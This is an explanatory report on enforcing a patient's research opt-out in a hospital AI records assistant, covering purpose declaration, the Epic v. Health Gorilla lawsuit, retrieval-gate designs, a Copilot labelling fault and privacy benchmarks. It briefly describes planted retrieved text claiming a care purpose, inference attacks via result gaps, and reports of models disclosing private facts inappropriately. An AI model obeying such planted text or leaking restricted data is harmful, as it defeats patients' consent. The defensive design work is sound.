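Even with perfect labels, the assistant can't honour Mrs Dunne's choice unless it has the right purpose for each question. The user can declare the purpose, the hospital can assign it based on the setting in which the question is asked, or a model can infer it from the conversation.

| Method | Who can be wrong | Who can lie | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
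| Declared | The user | The user | A statement with a name and a time |
| Assigned | Staff who set up the workspaces, project register or staff lists | A user who picks the wrong workspace or project | The approval or appointment behind the decision |
| Inferred | The model | A user who hides the reason | The conversation and the model's verdict |

### Asking the user

The simplest design is a menu beside the question box, with entries such as "care" and "research". The ward doctor picks "care" for the treatment question, the researcher picks "research" for the trial candidates, and the doctor switches to "research" for the paper. If everyone is honest and careful, the system identifies all three purposes correctly.

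The menu is most likely to show the wrong purpose when the doctor is working on the paper. It is still set to "care" from the treatment question, and the doctor, who is thinking about the paper, may not remember to change it. The doctor may also sincerely regard learning from an unusual case as part of looking after patients. And a doctor who has learned that selecting "research" leads to a refusal has a reason to leave the menu on "care".

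A preset answer also makes poor evidence. If every log entry reads "care" unless somebody changed it, an auditor can't tell whether a user stated a false purpose or just left the menu alone. The hospital could require users to choose a purpose for each question, but nearly all of Scout's tasks were for direct care, and people who give the same answer that often will probably stop reading the menu.

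### GuardDog and Health Gorilla

American health care already relies widely on declared purposes. Two national frameworks, TEFCA and Carequality, let a provider request a patient's record from other providers by stating that the request is for treatment. The law largely requires providers to share records with one another, so the system depends heavily on health information networks, the companies that connect providers. These networks are responsible for vetting the clients who want records, according to Healthcare Dive.

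On 13 January 2026 Epic, the health records company, sued one of these networks, Health Gorilla, and several of its clients in a federal court in California. Three health systems and OCHIN, a health technology provider, joined the suit. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that the defendants obtained nearly 300,000 records by claiming to treat the patients, then made money from the records, partly by marketing them to lawyers seeking clients for class actions. They also allege that defendants hid behind shell companies, fictitious websites and fake provider numbers.

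One client, GuardDog Telehealth, has since admitted that it obtained medical records "by asserting a treatment purpose" and gave them to law firms. Epic attributes about 6,000 of the records to GuardDog, according to Paubox, so the admissions concern perhaps 2% of the total. GuardDog and the plaintiffs filed an agreed judgment on 13 March. Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) quotes GuardDog's statement that it had meant to manage chronic illnesses and monitor patients remotely, but that this "did not happen". For as long as it existed, its business was to request, review and summarise medical records for law firms. GuardDog also admitted that its predecessor company had supplied law firms in a similar way from 2022 to 2024.

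Healthcare Dive seems to overstate this by calling it an admission of fraudulent requests. According to Awesome Capital (2026), GuardDog neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the complaint, and said it had believed its activities were permissible after talking to Health Gorilla and Unit 387, a data broker that first gave it access.

GuardDog's co-owner, Justine Hanna, still maintains that the purpose was treatment, even when the records went to law firms. In a statement that Health Gorilla published, she said that the patients had signed authorisations and that GuardDog understood the records would assist in treating them. Her account is hard to reconcile with GuardDog's admission that its actual business was supplying law firms, although a plan for treatment can be real even if it fails. The patients' authorisations might have justified giving records to their lawyers, but GuardDog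 could then have declared that purpose and let the hospitals decide whether to release the records on that basis.

Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing, arguing mainly that it relied in good faith on what GuardDog told it. It cites 21 recorded meetings between July 2024 and November 2025, and a marketing case study the two companies wrote, in which GuardDog described its work as treatment. GuardDog stated in the judgment that it "understood and believed" Health Gorilla was aware of its real business, but did not state that it had ever told Health Gorilla so. Health Gorilla has also asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no actual knowledge of any wrongdoing. Epic responded in HealthLeaders that Health Gorilla had a responsibility to know why the data were being taken.

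The recordings may well help Health Gorilla in court, where what it knew is in dispute. They are much weaker evidence of the purpose of the requests, because they contain the same declaration repeated over 16 months by GuardDog, the company that wanted the records. Evidence that GuardDog had treated anyone would have had to come from another source.

The court has granted the injunction against GuardDog. It bars the company from both frameworks and from any further use of the records, and gave it a week to delete them. GuardDog pays no damages. Health API Guy's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* notes that GuardDog's admissions do not bind the other defendants, though the plaintiffs could use them as evidence. In June, Epic dropped its claims against another client, SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving over 100,000 records. Olsen's (2026) *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record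 misuse lawsuit* reports that SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them. Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists the rest of the case as pending.

SelfRx's answer points to another weakness of declarations, which is that they can be made in someone else's name. GuardDog likewise stated that Unit 387 had requested records under the name of GuardDog's predecessor without its knowledge. Unit 387 has not admitted this. If it is true, the logs record the wrong requester as well as the wrong purpose. Hospitals have the same problem on a small scale when a doctor leaves a computer logged in and someone else uses it.

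Epic says patterns of use exposed some of the companies. It alleges that one client, RavillaMed, took more than 17,000 records in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, but sent far fewer back. Real treatment produces new notes and results, so a clinic that only takes records is suspicious. RavillaMed has asked the court to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs also allege that defendants added clinically useless documents to the exchange to look like working clinics, so this kind of check can be gamed.

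A hospital could run a similar check on its own assistant by looking for users who declare "care" as their purpose for many patients but never write a note or order a test for any of them. This might catch a doctor who searches strangers' records, but it would miss Mrs Dunne's doctor using her passage for the paper, because that doctor is treating her and has written many notes in her chart.

### Assigning the purpose from the setting

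The hospital can avoid asking users why they are searching by fixing the purpose before a search begins. For example, it can give researchers a separate workspace with its own login, then treat every search there as research and every search in the clinical workspace as care. Both workspaces can use the same index, because the retrieval gate takes the purpose from the workspace and applies the opt-out accordingly.

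Like separate indexes, this fails to keep records from being used for the paper if the doctor can search for similar cases from the clinical workspace. Limiting that workspace to one patient's record at a time, as Scout does, prevents that search. The doctor could still ask about Mrs Dunne's own reaction to write it up, and could open other patients' charts one by one.

Treating every request in a clinical tool as care also gives misleadingly high accuracy. On Scout's tasks, it would have been right more than 90% of the time but would have misclassified all 1,714 research tasks, about five a day.

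The research workspace needs a check of its own, since choosing "research" doesn't make the research lawful. The hospital can require a project number and look it up in its register. The program should check that:

- the approval is still in force
- the user is on the project's team
- the approval covers the data and the kind of search
- the legal basis is one to which the opt-out applies

The researcher who wants trial candidates under section 251 approval would pass, and the gate would then leave Mrs Dunne out. The ward doctor's search would not run, because the doctor has no project for the paper. A project number is better evidence than a menu choice because someone other than the user approved the project before the search. It doesn't prove purpose, though, since a researcher with two studies, only one of them approved, can enter the approved number for both. To notice this, an auditor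 would have to compare the searches with the approved protocol, and a broad protocol will fit almost any search.

For the clinical workspace, the corresponding check is whether the user has a care relationship with the patient. The program can look for the patient on the doctor's appointment list, the ward's inpatient list or a referral. Mrs Dunne is on the ward and the doctor is on the ward team, so the doctor passes the check.

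This check limits the harm a false purpose can do. A doctor with 20 patients can misuse only those patients' records, rather than the whole hospital's. But the check doesn't establish whether the doctor is requesting Mrs Dunne's record to treat her or to write the paper, because the doctor has a reason to treat her in both cases.

Incomplete lists also cause wrongful refusals. Mrs Dunne's list may never include a heart specialist who advises a colleague by phone, or the pharmacist who checks her drugs. Somebody also has to choose the lists' time limits. A doctor may need her record the evening before a clinic, or a week after she goes home, when a late test result arrives. A short window blocks some of these doctors, but a long one leaves her record open to people who no longer treat her.

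### Emergencies

Suppose Mrs Dunne arrives unconscious at the emergency department. The doctor has no appointment with her and can't wait for a clerk to add one. Hospitals commonly handle this with an emergency override, often called "break the glass". The doctor gives a reason, the system opens the record at once, and somebody reviews the access later.

Mrs Dunne's research opt-out never restricts care, so emergency treatment never requires anyone to set it aside. The override only has to replace the missing proof of a care relationship. It should therefore set the purpose to care, for one named patient and for a limited time, and leave every other check running. If it skipped all checks, a doctor could use it to search the whole hospital for similar cases.

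In effect, the override lets the doctor declare a purpose, which a reviewer then checks. The review can work well because real emergencies leave traces that the doctor did not create alone, such as an ambulance record or an arrival time. If Mrs Dunne was never in the department that day, the reviewer has good reason to question the override.

Reviewers can't keep up if poor ordinary lists lead staff to use the override for routine work. At five minutes each, 100 overrides a day would take one reviewer more than eight hours. The remedy is to fix the lists so that overrides are rare enough to review properly.

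### Letting a model infer the purpose

A language model could read the conversation and classify each question by purpose, so the user wouldn't have to choose one from a menu. It should do well on the three requests as Mrs Dunne's doctor and the researcher worded them, since one mentions trial candidates and another mentions a paper. If the doctor leaves out "for a paper", the model has to guess the purpose, and honest doctors could easily leave those words out too.

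Scout's data suggest that this could happen often. The model that Yeh and colleagues used to sort the tasks classified more of them as unclear than as research, and some of the unclear ones could well have been research.

Research tasks are also so rare that even a fairly accurate model would raise many false alarms. On Scout's 80,465 tasks, a model that caught 90% of research tasks and wrongly flagged 2% of all others would miss about 170 research tasks and raise about 1,575 false alarms. About half of its alarms would be wrong. That is acceptable if an alarm only prompts a question, such as "Is this for a study or publication?", but much less acceptable if it hides Mrs Dunne's heart reaction from a doctor who is about to prescribe.

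The recent paper *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* tests a way to limit an agent to what the user has asked for. An agent's credentials often allow far more than that. A user might want a summary of some records, for example, while the agent also has permission to export or delete them. The proposed system turns each request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action the user requested, the data involved and any limits. Server code outside the model hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks each proposed action against it.

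A model can draft the certificate, but the certificate can only remove permissions that the organisation's standing policy already grants. This is also a good rule for purposes that a model infers. Signs of research could trigger a question or a stricter check, but a model's classification of a request as "looks like care" should never give access to a record that the workspace and the care relationship would not already permit.

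Three open-weight models each drafted certificates for 55 invented requests:

| Model | Right kind of action | Right limits on the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 58% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 78% | 18% |

The models were much better at recognising that a user wanted to read or delete something than at identifying which records the user meant. The models are fairly old, and current ones would probably do better. A separate comparison without language models gives some support to assigning purpose by setting. On 176 invented tasks, fixed rules picked the right kind of action 68% of the time. Rules that also used the product flow, apparently the part of the software the request came through, reached 86%.

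The main test ran the models through the whole system in 306 trials. In 198 of these, the request was ambiguous or something in the task pushed the agent beyond it. The system accepted 40 actions that went further than the user had asked, but it held them all as drafts and carried out none. Of the 108 harmless trials, none finished without review and only 36 produced a draft. Most of the others failed because the model wrote a malformed command. In a reanalysis of the recorded trials, stricter rules for certificates would have stopped all 40 excessive drafts, but would also have reduced the useful drafts from 36 to 15.

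None of this measures whether a system can honour consent. The categories are kinds of action, such as reading, summarising and exporting, so Mrs Dunne's treatment question and the paper question would fall into the same categories. The certificates record only what the user's message expresses and deliberately exclude the user's private aims. The limits on data could help a little, because a certificate for Mrs Dunne's record would not cover a search for similar patients.

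The count of zero harmful actions is also less reassuring for an assistant that searches records than for an agent that changes them. A proposed deletion can wait until somebody approves it, but an assistant has already released a passage once it includes it in an answer.

### When the purpose changes within a chat

The system needs a purpose for each request, because a purpose set when the chat opens will be wrong once the ward doctor moves from treating Mrs Dunne to working on the paper.

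Intent certificates are a usable way to establish why a request is being made. A certificate can expire after a set time, after a number of turns, or once the system has done what the user asked. The system then rereads the user's latest message or asks for clarification. Only the user's own messages can support a new certificate, not attachments, retrieved text or the model's earlier answers. A note in the index containing the words "this request is for direct care" would therefore not change the purpose.

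A message that combines several steps gets a separate certificate for each. If the doctor types "what helped her heart last time, and find me similar cases for a paper", the assistant can answer the first half and send the doctor to the research workspace for the second, so it doesn't have to refuse the treatment question because of the research request. This doesn't help when the doctor wants a single search for both reasons, because that search can't be split.

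The research workspace also has to start with an empty prompt. Otherwise the myocarditis passage bypasses the gate in the chat history. Switching back to care should be quick and should open the clinical workspace on Mrs Dunne's full record, so that switching to research doesn't slow down her treatment.

Gradual changes of purpose are harder to detect. The doctor might ask what helped Mrs Dunne, then how quickly her blood tests improved, then for the dates in a table, and finally for "all of that as a case report". A doctor treating her could ordinarily make any of the earlier requests. The last one reveals a different purpose, but it needs no retrieval because everything is already in the prompt. A system that checks the purpose only when it searches would let it through, so the check has to run on every request to the model.

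Even then, the doctor can open the research workspace and type in the details of Mrs Dunne's reaction from memory. A gate on the index can't stop that, because the information now comes from the doctor.

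## Filtering the search by purpose

Once a hospital has determined the purpose of a request, a program called the retrieval gate has to compare that purpose with each patient's choice before any text reaches the language model. The gate applies a rule from database research almost two decades older than retrieval assistants.

### Purposes stored with the data

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002), named after the doctor's oath of confidentiality, proposes that a database should store the purposes for which an organisation collected personal information alongside the information itself, and run only queries consistent with those purposes. These are two of the paper's ten principles. Others require the person's consent to the purposes, deletion of the data once it has served them, and a way for the person to check that the database complies.

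In one example, an online bookshop adds a "purpose" column to its customer and order tables. Bob, a customer, is happy for the shop to recommend books based on his orders, but he doesn't want his orders used in its published lists of what people in each region are buying. The column lets the database include Bob's orders in a query for recommendations and leave them out of a query for the regional lists.

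Agrawal and colleagues point out that recording one choice per person can be too coarse. Bob might accept sales calls at home but not at work, and a database that records only "Bob accepts sales calls" would release both numbers. Recording a choice for each item solves this, though they expected it to make every check substantially slower. A research opt-out needs only one entry per patient, because it covers the whole record.

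### The purpose tree

A plain list of purposes doesn't show how they relate. If a patient refuses research, a program needs some way to work out that she has also refused a clinical trial. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arrange purposes in a purpose tree, as HL7 does with its codes. A small tree for Mrs Dunne's hospital might look like this:

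- Any use
  - Direct care
  - Secondary use
    - Research
      - Trial recruitment
      - Case report
    - Planning
    - Billing

Each item of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. The compliance test starts by expanding both lists. An allowed purpose brings in everything below it in the tree, while a prohibited purpose brings in everything below it and everything above it. If *A* is the expanded allowed list and *P* is the expanded prohibited list, a request with purpose *r* passes if and only if:

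*r* ∈ *A* and *r* ∉ *P*

A purpose that appears on both the allowed and prohibited lists therefore fails. For Mrs Dunne, the hospital would allow "any use" and prohibit "research" and "planning". Every purpose in the tree falls under "any use", so the first condition always holds and the result depends only on the prohibited list.

| Request purpose | Example | On the expanded prohibited list? | Result |
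|---|---|---|---|
| Direct care | The ward doctor's treatment question | No | Release |
| Trial recruitment | The researcher's search for candidates | Yes, below research | Withhold |
| Case report | The ward doctor's search for the paper | Yes, below research | Withhold |
| Billing | A clerk's request for the discharge letter | No | Release, if other rules allow it |
| Secondary use | A vaguely described project | Yes, above research | Withhold |
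| Any use | A request with no stated purpose | Yes, above research | Withhold |

The search withholds the record from a request for "secondary use", even though Mrs Dunne has refused only some secondary uses, because someone who gets the data for secondary use in general could then use them for research. HL7's draft standard also extends a refusal to broader purposes, but not to narrower ones, so it would let the trial request through.

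A request with no stated purpose belongs at the top of the tree because it could be for any use. The filter therefore withholds the records of Mrs Dunne and everyone else who has prohibited any use, while other patients' records stay available. If it released the withheld records, a researcher could get around the opt-out by leaving the purpose blank.

A programmer can easily get this case wrong by storing a missing purpose as an empty value and checking only the prohibited list. The program then finds no match and releases the passage. Requiring the purpose to be on the allowed list as well prevents this, because an empty value isn't on that list. A 2004 paper by Byun and colleagues had already made refusal the default for any purpose missing from the allowed list. This default can cause a wrongful refusal if a software fault drops the purpose from a doctor's treatment question, so the assistant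 should then ask for the purpose instead of replying that it found nothing.

The test handles exceptions badly. If Mrs Dunne agrees to join one heart study, adding the study to her allowed list has no effect, because the prohibition on research still covers it. The hospital could replace that prohibition with separate ones for every other kind of research, but any kind it added to the tree later would then be allowed. A simpler solution is to look up her consents first and skip the test for the heart study. In England the program has to check the project register first anyway.

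Whether an opt-out covers a new purpose also depends on where that purpose is placed in the tree. Mrs Dunne's opt-out covers "training an AI model" if the hospital puts it under research, but not if somebody puts it next to billing. The hospital's data protection staff should make that decision, not whoever is editing the software.

### Where to put the filter

In an ordinary database table, removing the rows that fail the test doesn't affect the other rows. But a vector search returns a fixed number of passages, so the outcome depends on when the program applies the test. If the gate removes a passage after the search, that passage may have taken the place of one the researcher could have used.

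Chen, Tackman and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built an assistant that filters after the search. It finds the closest passages in the whole index, checks each one against a permissions database, and gives the model only those the user may see. This filter is easy to add to an existing assistant because the search stays the same.

The main drawback is lost results. Suppose a search returns 20 passages, each from a different patient, and 5% of patients have opted out, whatever their illness. A research search then loses one passage on average, and about 36% of searches lose none. If 40% have opted out, the search loses eight on average, leaving the researcher with 12, even though many permitted passages may have ranked just below the top 20. The program can compensate by fetching more. With 40% opted out, it has to fetch about 33 passages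 to end up with 20 on average, or 45 to be about 99% sure of having enough.

Real losses will be more uneven, because one patient can have many similar passages. If Mrs Dunne's notes discuss her myocarditis in 15 places, a search for that reaction could return all 15, leaving the researcher with only five passages from other patients.

The gaps can also reveal what the filter removed. A researcher who gets 19 passages instead of the usual 20 can infer that an opted-out patient matched the question. The researcher could then add details such as the drug, the month and the treatment, check whether the gap remains, and learn a good deal about the patient without reading any of her record. Fetching extra passages hides the gap as long as the assistant doesn't display the original ranks, but it may make the search noticeably slower.

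Few defences address this sort of repeated probing. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 papers and separated attacks on known questions or records from attacks that range over many unknown ones. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 covered the broader kind, but only two of the 56 defence papers did.

Filtering before the search largely avoids both lost results and telltale gaps. The program works out which patients pass the test and compares the question only with their passages. It can then return the 20 closest permitted passages, if that many exist, and it never ranks Mrs Dunne's. In systems that also match keywords, withheld passages can still affect scores slightly, because common scoring formulas give more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, including the part that researchers may not see.

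Filtering first can slow the search. To avoid comparing the question with every vector, a large index usually links each vector to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. If the filter excludes many vectors, the search can run out of permitted links and miss good passages. It can avoid this by passing through excluded vectors without returning them, but that takes longer. The effect should be small when 5% of patients have opted out, but a hospital where 40% have opted out should measure it.

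Complicated rules can slow the search further. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) gives the example of 1,000 detailed policies that add as many as 3,000 conditions to a single database query. A research opt-out is much simpler, because the rule is the same for everyone and only the yes-or-no entry for each patient differs. For a million patients, those entries fit in 125 kilobytes.

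The third design is a separate index for each purpose. The research index contains no passages from opted-out patients, so searches are fast and leave no gaps in the results. Having two indexes failed earlier in Mrs Dunne's case because the ward doctor would have used the ward's index for the paper. That problem disappears if the system chooses the index by the purpose of the request rather than the doctor's role. But when a patient opts out, researchers can still find her passages until somebody deletes them from the research index. The number of indexes also grows if each study has its own list of consenting patients.

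| | Filter after the search | Filter before the search | Separate indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage through ranking | Gaps can show that an opted-out patient matched | Little or none | None |
| Lost results, out of 20 | One at 5% opted out, eight at 40%, unless the program fetches more | None in an exact search, possibly some in a faster approximate one | None, if the index is up to date |
| Speed | Fast, but slower with extra fetching | Can drop when the filter excludes many passages | Fastest |
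| Cost | Small change to an existing system | Needs a database that can filter during a search | Storage and upkeep for every extra index |
| When a new opt-out takes effect | Next search | Next search | After someone updates the index |

A hospital may be able to change designs without buying a different product. Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, can control access to whole indexes and to individual documents, according to *ARBITER* (2025). For a research opt-out, filtering before the search seems the best choice, because it protects the patient and the researcher loses few results.

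### What to tell the researcher

A researcher needs to know that the results are incomplete. If people who opt out tend to be sicker or younger than other patients, a study that leaves them out may reach the wrong answer. But a message about a particular omission can reveal the information the opt-out was meant to protect.

Chen and colleagues tested their assistant with 40 invented patient profiles and limited some users to three of them. When a restricted user asked about the treatment of a patient called Lisa Nguyen, the assistant replied that it had no access to her treatment plan and suggested asking a particular user who did. That reply is helpful when the colleague is allowed to give the answer. In a research search, it would suggest that Lisa Nguyen was a patient who had opted out, and would direct the researcher to someone who could get around her choice.

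A better approach is to tell the researcher, with every research search, that the results leave out any patients whose data the project may not use. The notice should be the same whether or not the filter removed anyone, and it shouldn't include a count. Ordinary code can add it, so the model never needs information about what the gate withheld. The hospital can separately tell each project roughly what share of all the hospital's patients the filter excludes, so the researcher can allow for possible bias.

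If a researcher types in the name of an opted-out patient, the reply should be the same as for somebody who has never visited the hospital. A researcher who already knows that Mrs Dunne was on the ward could still infer her opt-out from her absence from the results. The research workspace can make this harder by not accepting names at all.

### What current systems have shown

The strongest evidence that purpose filtering can work on a large scale comes from LinkedIn. *Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan et al., 2025) describes a system that applies more than a billion members' choices to the company's stored data. In its example, one member lets LinkedIn use their employer but not their education for advertising, and their education but not their employer for job matching.

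Data Guard works in four steps:

1. Staff label the data, for example marking a column as "education".
2. They write a rule for each combination of purpose and label, such as "for advertising, show education only if the member allows it".
3. The system turns these rules into a filtered view of each table for each purpose.
4. When a program asks for a table, the system gives it the view for that program's purpose.

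LinkedIn stores members' choices in compressed lists small enough to keep in memory. A list of 200 million member numbers takes about 134 megabytes. LinkedIn refreshes the lists on a schedule that depends on its legal obligations. It also arranges its purposes in a hierarchy, as Byun and colleagues do, except that a purpose can sit under several broader ones. If a purpose inherits conflicting rules, the stricter one applies.

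The system covers more than 50 purposes and 20,000 table accesses a day. In case studies of some critical uses, it increased processing time by 13.2% on average. Removing whole rows can save time, because later steps have less data to process. These figures are strong evidence that purpose filtering is fast enough for a hospital, but they don't measure how often the system released something it should have withheld.

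Some of LinkedIn's choices would work badly for a hospital assistant. Tran and colleagues give each program a login, called a service account, with one assigned purpose. If an assistant used one account for everybody, its searches for Mrs Dunne's treatment and for the paper would therefore have the same purpose. The hospital would need at least one account for the clinical workspace and another for the research workspace.

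Data Guard can also replace a withheld value with an empty one, so an analyst can't tell whether a member refused permission or never filled in the field. In a medical table, an empty entry for drug reactions could look like "none". Leaving out the whole patient, as England's opt-out requires, avoids this. Developers can also rerun an old query with members' choices as they stood at the time. This is useful for an audit, but a hospital would have to block it for new research so that nobody could search using last year's opt-outs.

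Chen and Taipalus tested filtering within a vector search. Their system gives each role access to certain medical topics. GPT-3.5 identifies the topic of a question, and the program then searches only passages on that topic, provided the user's role permits it. On 500 questions, the share of retrieved material that was relevant rose from 0.89 with an unfiltered search to 0.95 with the filtered one, and a score for answer correctness rose from 0.49 to 0.56.

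Filtering doesn't have to make answers worse, but the improvement probably comes from matching topics. With the filter, a question about symptoms no longer brings up passages about treatment. An opt-out filter removes passages by person rather than by topic, so there is no reason to expect the same gain, and it may remove the most relevant passage.

Their evidence on access control consists of selected examples, with no error rate, and one example contradicts the written policy. The policy lists symptoms among the clinical topics that only doctors can open, yet a patient who asked about the symptoms of leukaemia got an answer. The error is harmless with general medical information, but it shows how easily a database's permissions can differ from the policy people think they have set.

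Access in that system depends on roles. *Data Product MCP* (2026) describes an assistant for company data that also checks purpose. In its one demonstration, a user with access to customer data asks for a file of the top customers for a luxury email campaign, and the system blocks the query because the data's terms don't permit that use. This case closely resembles the ward doctor's request for the paper, in which a permitted person has a forbidden purpose. But the user stated the purpose openly, and an AI component helped decide whether the terms allowed it.

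Brinkhege and Menon (2026), in *DAVE*, set out a more complete design. It lets an organisation answer a partner's questions about private documents without handing the documents over. It has four layers:

1. Screening the question against the agreed purpose.
2. Filtering passages by policy during retrieval.
3. Including the policy in the model's instructions.
4. Checking the answer before sending it.

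Brinkhege and Menon count it as a violation when an authorised person obtains information for an unauthorised purpose. They treat the model as only partly trustworthy, so the design can't rely only on instructing it. They have begun to connect a prototype to existing data-sharing software, but they have not built or tested all four layers. Nobody knows yet how many violations the design would prevent or how many legitimate answers it would block. The design takes the purpose from a contract that covers a whole session, which suits a business partner better than a doctor who switches from treating a patient to working on a paper mid-session.

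### Correct rules and faulty code

The DAVE design assumes that its software works as intended. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed how much depends on that assumption. Copilot Chat answers workers' questions using their emails and files. An organisation can label an email as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it.

On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot was summarising such emails anyway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue". Copilot was picking up emails in Sent Items and Drafts despite their labels. Other folders appeared unaffected. Customers had set their policies correctly, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, but the code didn't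 apply them.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The company acknowledged in a statement to the BBC, also reported by GMX, that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails, and said it had sent a correction to business customers worldwide.

The customers had restricted what Copilot could do with the emails as well as who could read them, so Microsoft's point about access doesn't answer their complaint, though it may well be true. If a hospital's assistant used Mrs Dunne's passage for the paper, the hospital could offer the same defence, since the ward doctor could already open her record, but her opt-out would still have failed.

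The incident probably involved few patient records in England, because under NHS guidance Copilot agents should not access patient record systems. But the same kind of fault could occur in an assistant that searches those records, and its users might not notice.

A test with a confidential email in the inbox would have missed the fault, but the same email in Sent Items would have revealed it. A hospital that tests its gate with a fictitious opted-out patient should therefore put passages about her in every place the assistant searches, including letters, scans, test results and meeting notes.

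A second check just before the passages enter the prompt would also help, and checking 20 passages takes almost no time. Someone other than the author of the first filter should write it, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. If the filter before the search works, the second check will never find anything to remove, so the program should stop all research searches and alert staff if it does. LinkedIn also looks for failures afterwards by monitoring its logs for programs that may have bypassed the filtered tables. Neither method will detect an opt-out that is missing from the list itself.

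### When a doctor needs the hidden data

Under a research opt-out, Mrs Dunne's prohibited list never includes direct care, so the compliance test answers most of the common objection that filtering may cause a doctor to miss something important.

The objection has more force against designs that try to release as little as possible for each request. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) propose such a design for personal records in *Share No More Than the Request Requires*. They say that a cardiologist checking drug interactions, for example, doesn't need psychiatric session notes. But some psychiatric drugs affect the heart's rhythm, and a session note could be the only record that mentions one. A gate for research opt-outs doesn't need to judge medical relevance, and a hospital would be wise not to add that task.

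A wrong request purpose can still hide data from a doctor. If the system classifies the treatment question as research, the gate withholds the myocarditis passage, and the model may tell the doctor that Mrs Dunne has no history of heart reactions. The doctor can't tell this from a true answer. Whenever the gate withholds something from a doctor in the clinical workspace, the assistant should warn that its search was incomplete and link to the full record. The warning doesn't have to mention an opt-out. It would leak information in the research workspace, but Mrs Dunne's doctor is allowed to see her whole record.

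It is harder to know what to do when one patient's data could help treat another. Suppose Mrs Dunne's steroids stop working, and her doctor asks the assistant for similar cases to find an alternative. The closest match is Mr Hale, who has opted out of research. The doctor's purpose is neither research nor Mr Hale's care, so his opt-out doesn't clearly settle whether the assistant may use his record.

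The purpose tree doesn't record whose care a request is for. If it has a single entry for direct care, the test would release Mr Hale's passage, but a check for a care relationship would withhold it because Mrs Dunne's doctor doesn't treat him. The hospital could split the entry into "care of this patient" and "care of another patient" and ask its data protection staff to rule on the second. If they rule against it, the doctor may miss the one case that would have helped Mrs Dunne. An anonymised summary of Mr Hale's treatment would avoid the conflict, but such a rare case is hard to make anonymous.

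## Relying on the model to respect the restriction

A retrieval gate keeps a restricted passage away from the language model. The hospital could instead let the passage into the prompt and rely on instructions or training to stop the model from using it for the wrong purpose. In Mrs Dunne's case, the prompt would contain her myocarditis passage and a note that her data may be used for her care but not for research. The model would use the passage to answer the treatment question and ignore it when the doctor turned to the paper.

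### The case for letting the model judge

Writing a rule for every situation soon becomes impractical. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten invented people with an average of 147 recorded facts each, such as a diagnosis or a salary, and about 46 everyday tasks, such as applying for a loan. That makes roughly 6,700 combinations of fact and task per person, and a fact that one task requires may be inappropriate to share in another. People handle this with a general sense of what is appropriate, and language models have learned some of that sense from their training text.

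A gate is also coarse, because it releases or withholds whole passages. A model could be more precise, for example by passing on only the part about the brother when the GP's sentence covers both siblings.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *PERMIT* that access control determines whether information reaches the model, but not what the model does with it. For example, the ward doctor's request to turn the chat into a case report needs no new search.

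When the restriction is a research opt-out, the number of norms is a weak argument, because a single rule covers the whole record. Coarseness matters only for the occasional document about several people. The argument about use after retrieval is much stronger, because an opt-out restricts what people do with the data.

### Contextual integrity and the place of purpose

Most research on models' privacy judgement starts from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by five parameters. All five have to fit the norms of the setting. One of them, the transmission principle, is the terms on which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "with the patient's consent".

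| Parameter | Treatment question | Paper question |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Mrs Dunne | Mrs Dunne |
| Sender | The hospital's record store | The hospital's record store |
| Recipient | Ward doctor | Ward doctor |
| Information type | Clinical history | Clinical history |
| Transmission principle | For her care | For a publication |

Purpose is not one of the five parameters, so researchers have to decide where to record it. When Thornton and colleagues gave models their HIPAA court cases, they entered the purpose of each disclosure as its transmission principle. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with the task that the sender assigns. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) lists purpose separately, alongside social role and norms. The choice makes little difference as long as purpose appears somewhere. If a system records the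 first four parameters but leaves the transmission principle vague, it can't distinguish Mrs Dunne's two requests.

The theory also fits an opt-out less well because it compares a flow with norms that people in a setting share, while an opt-out is one patient's choice. A model can't work out Mrs Dunne's choice from those norms, so somebody has to put it in the prompt. The model may then reveal it, for example by telling the ward doctor that it can't use her record because she refused research.

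### How well models judge unaided

Early tests were simple. ConfAIde (2024) found that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens (2024) showed that a model's stated views on privacy may not predict how it acts.

CIMemories tests a setup closer to that of an assistant with a full record in its prompt. The model receives all of a person's facts, a task and a recipient, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord, and writes the message. To set the correct answers, Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each fact was appropriate to share from the standpoints of people who care a lot, somewhat or very little about privacy. They kept only the judgements that were the same from all three standpoints, so the test covers fairly clear cases.

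Each model wrote every message five times. The violation rate is the share of facts that appeared even once in a message where they didn't belong. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the messages included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
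| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

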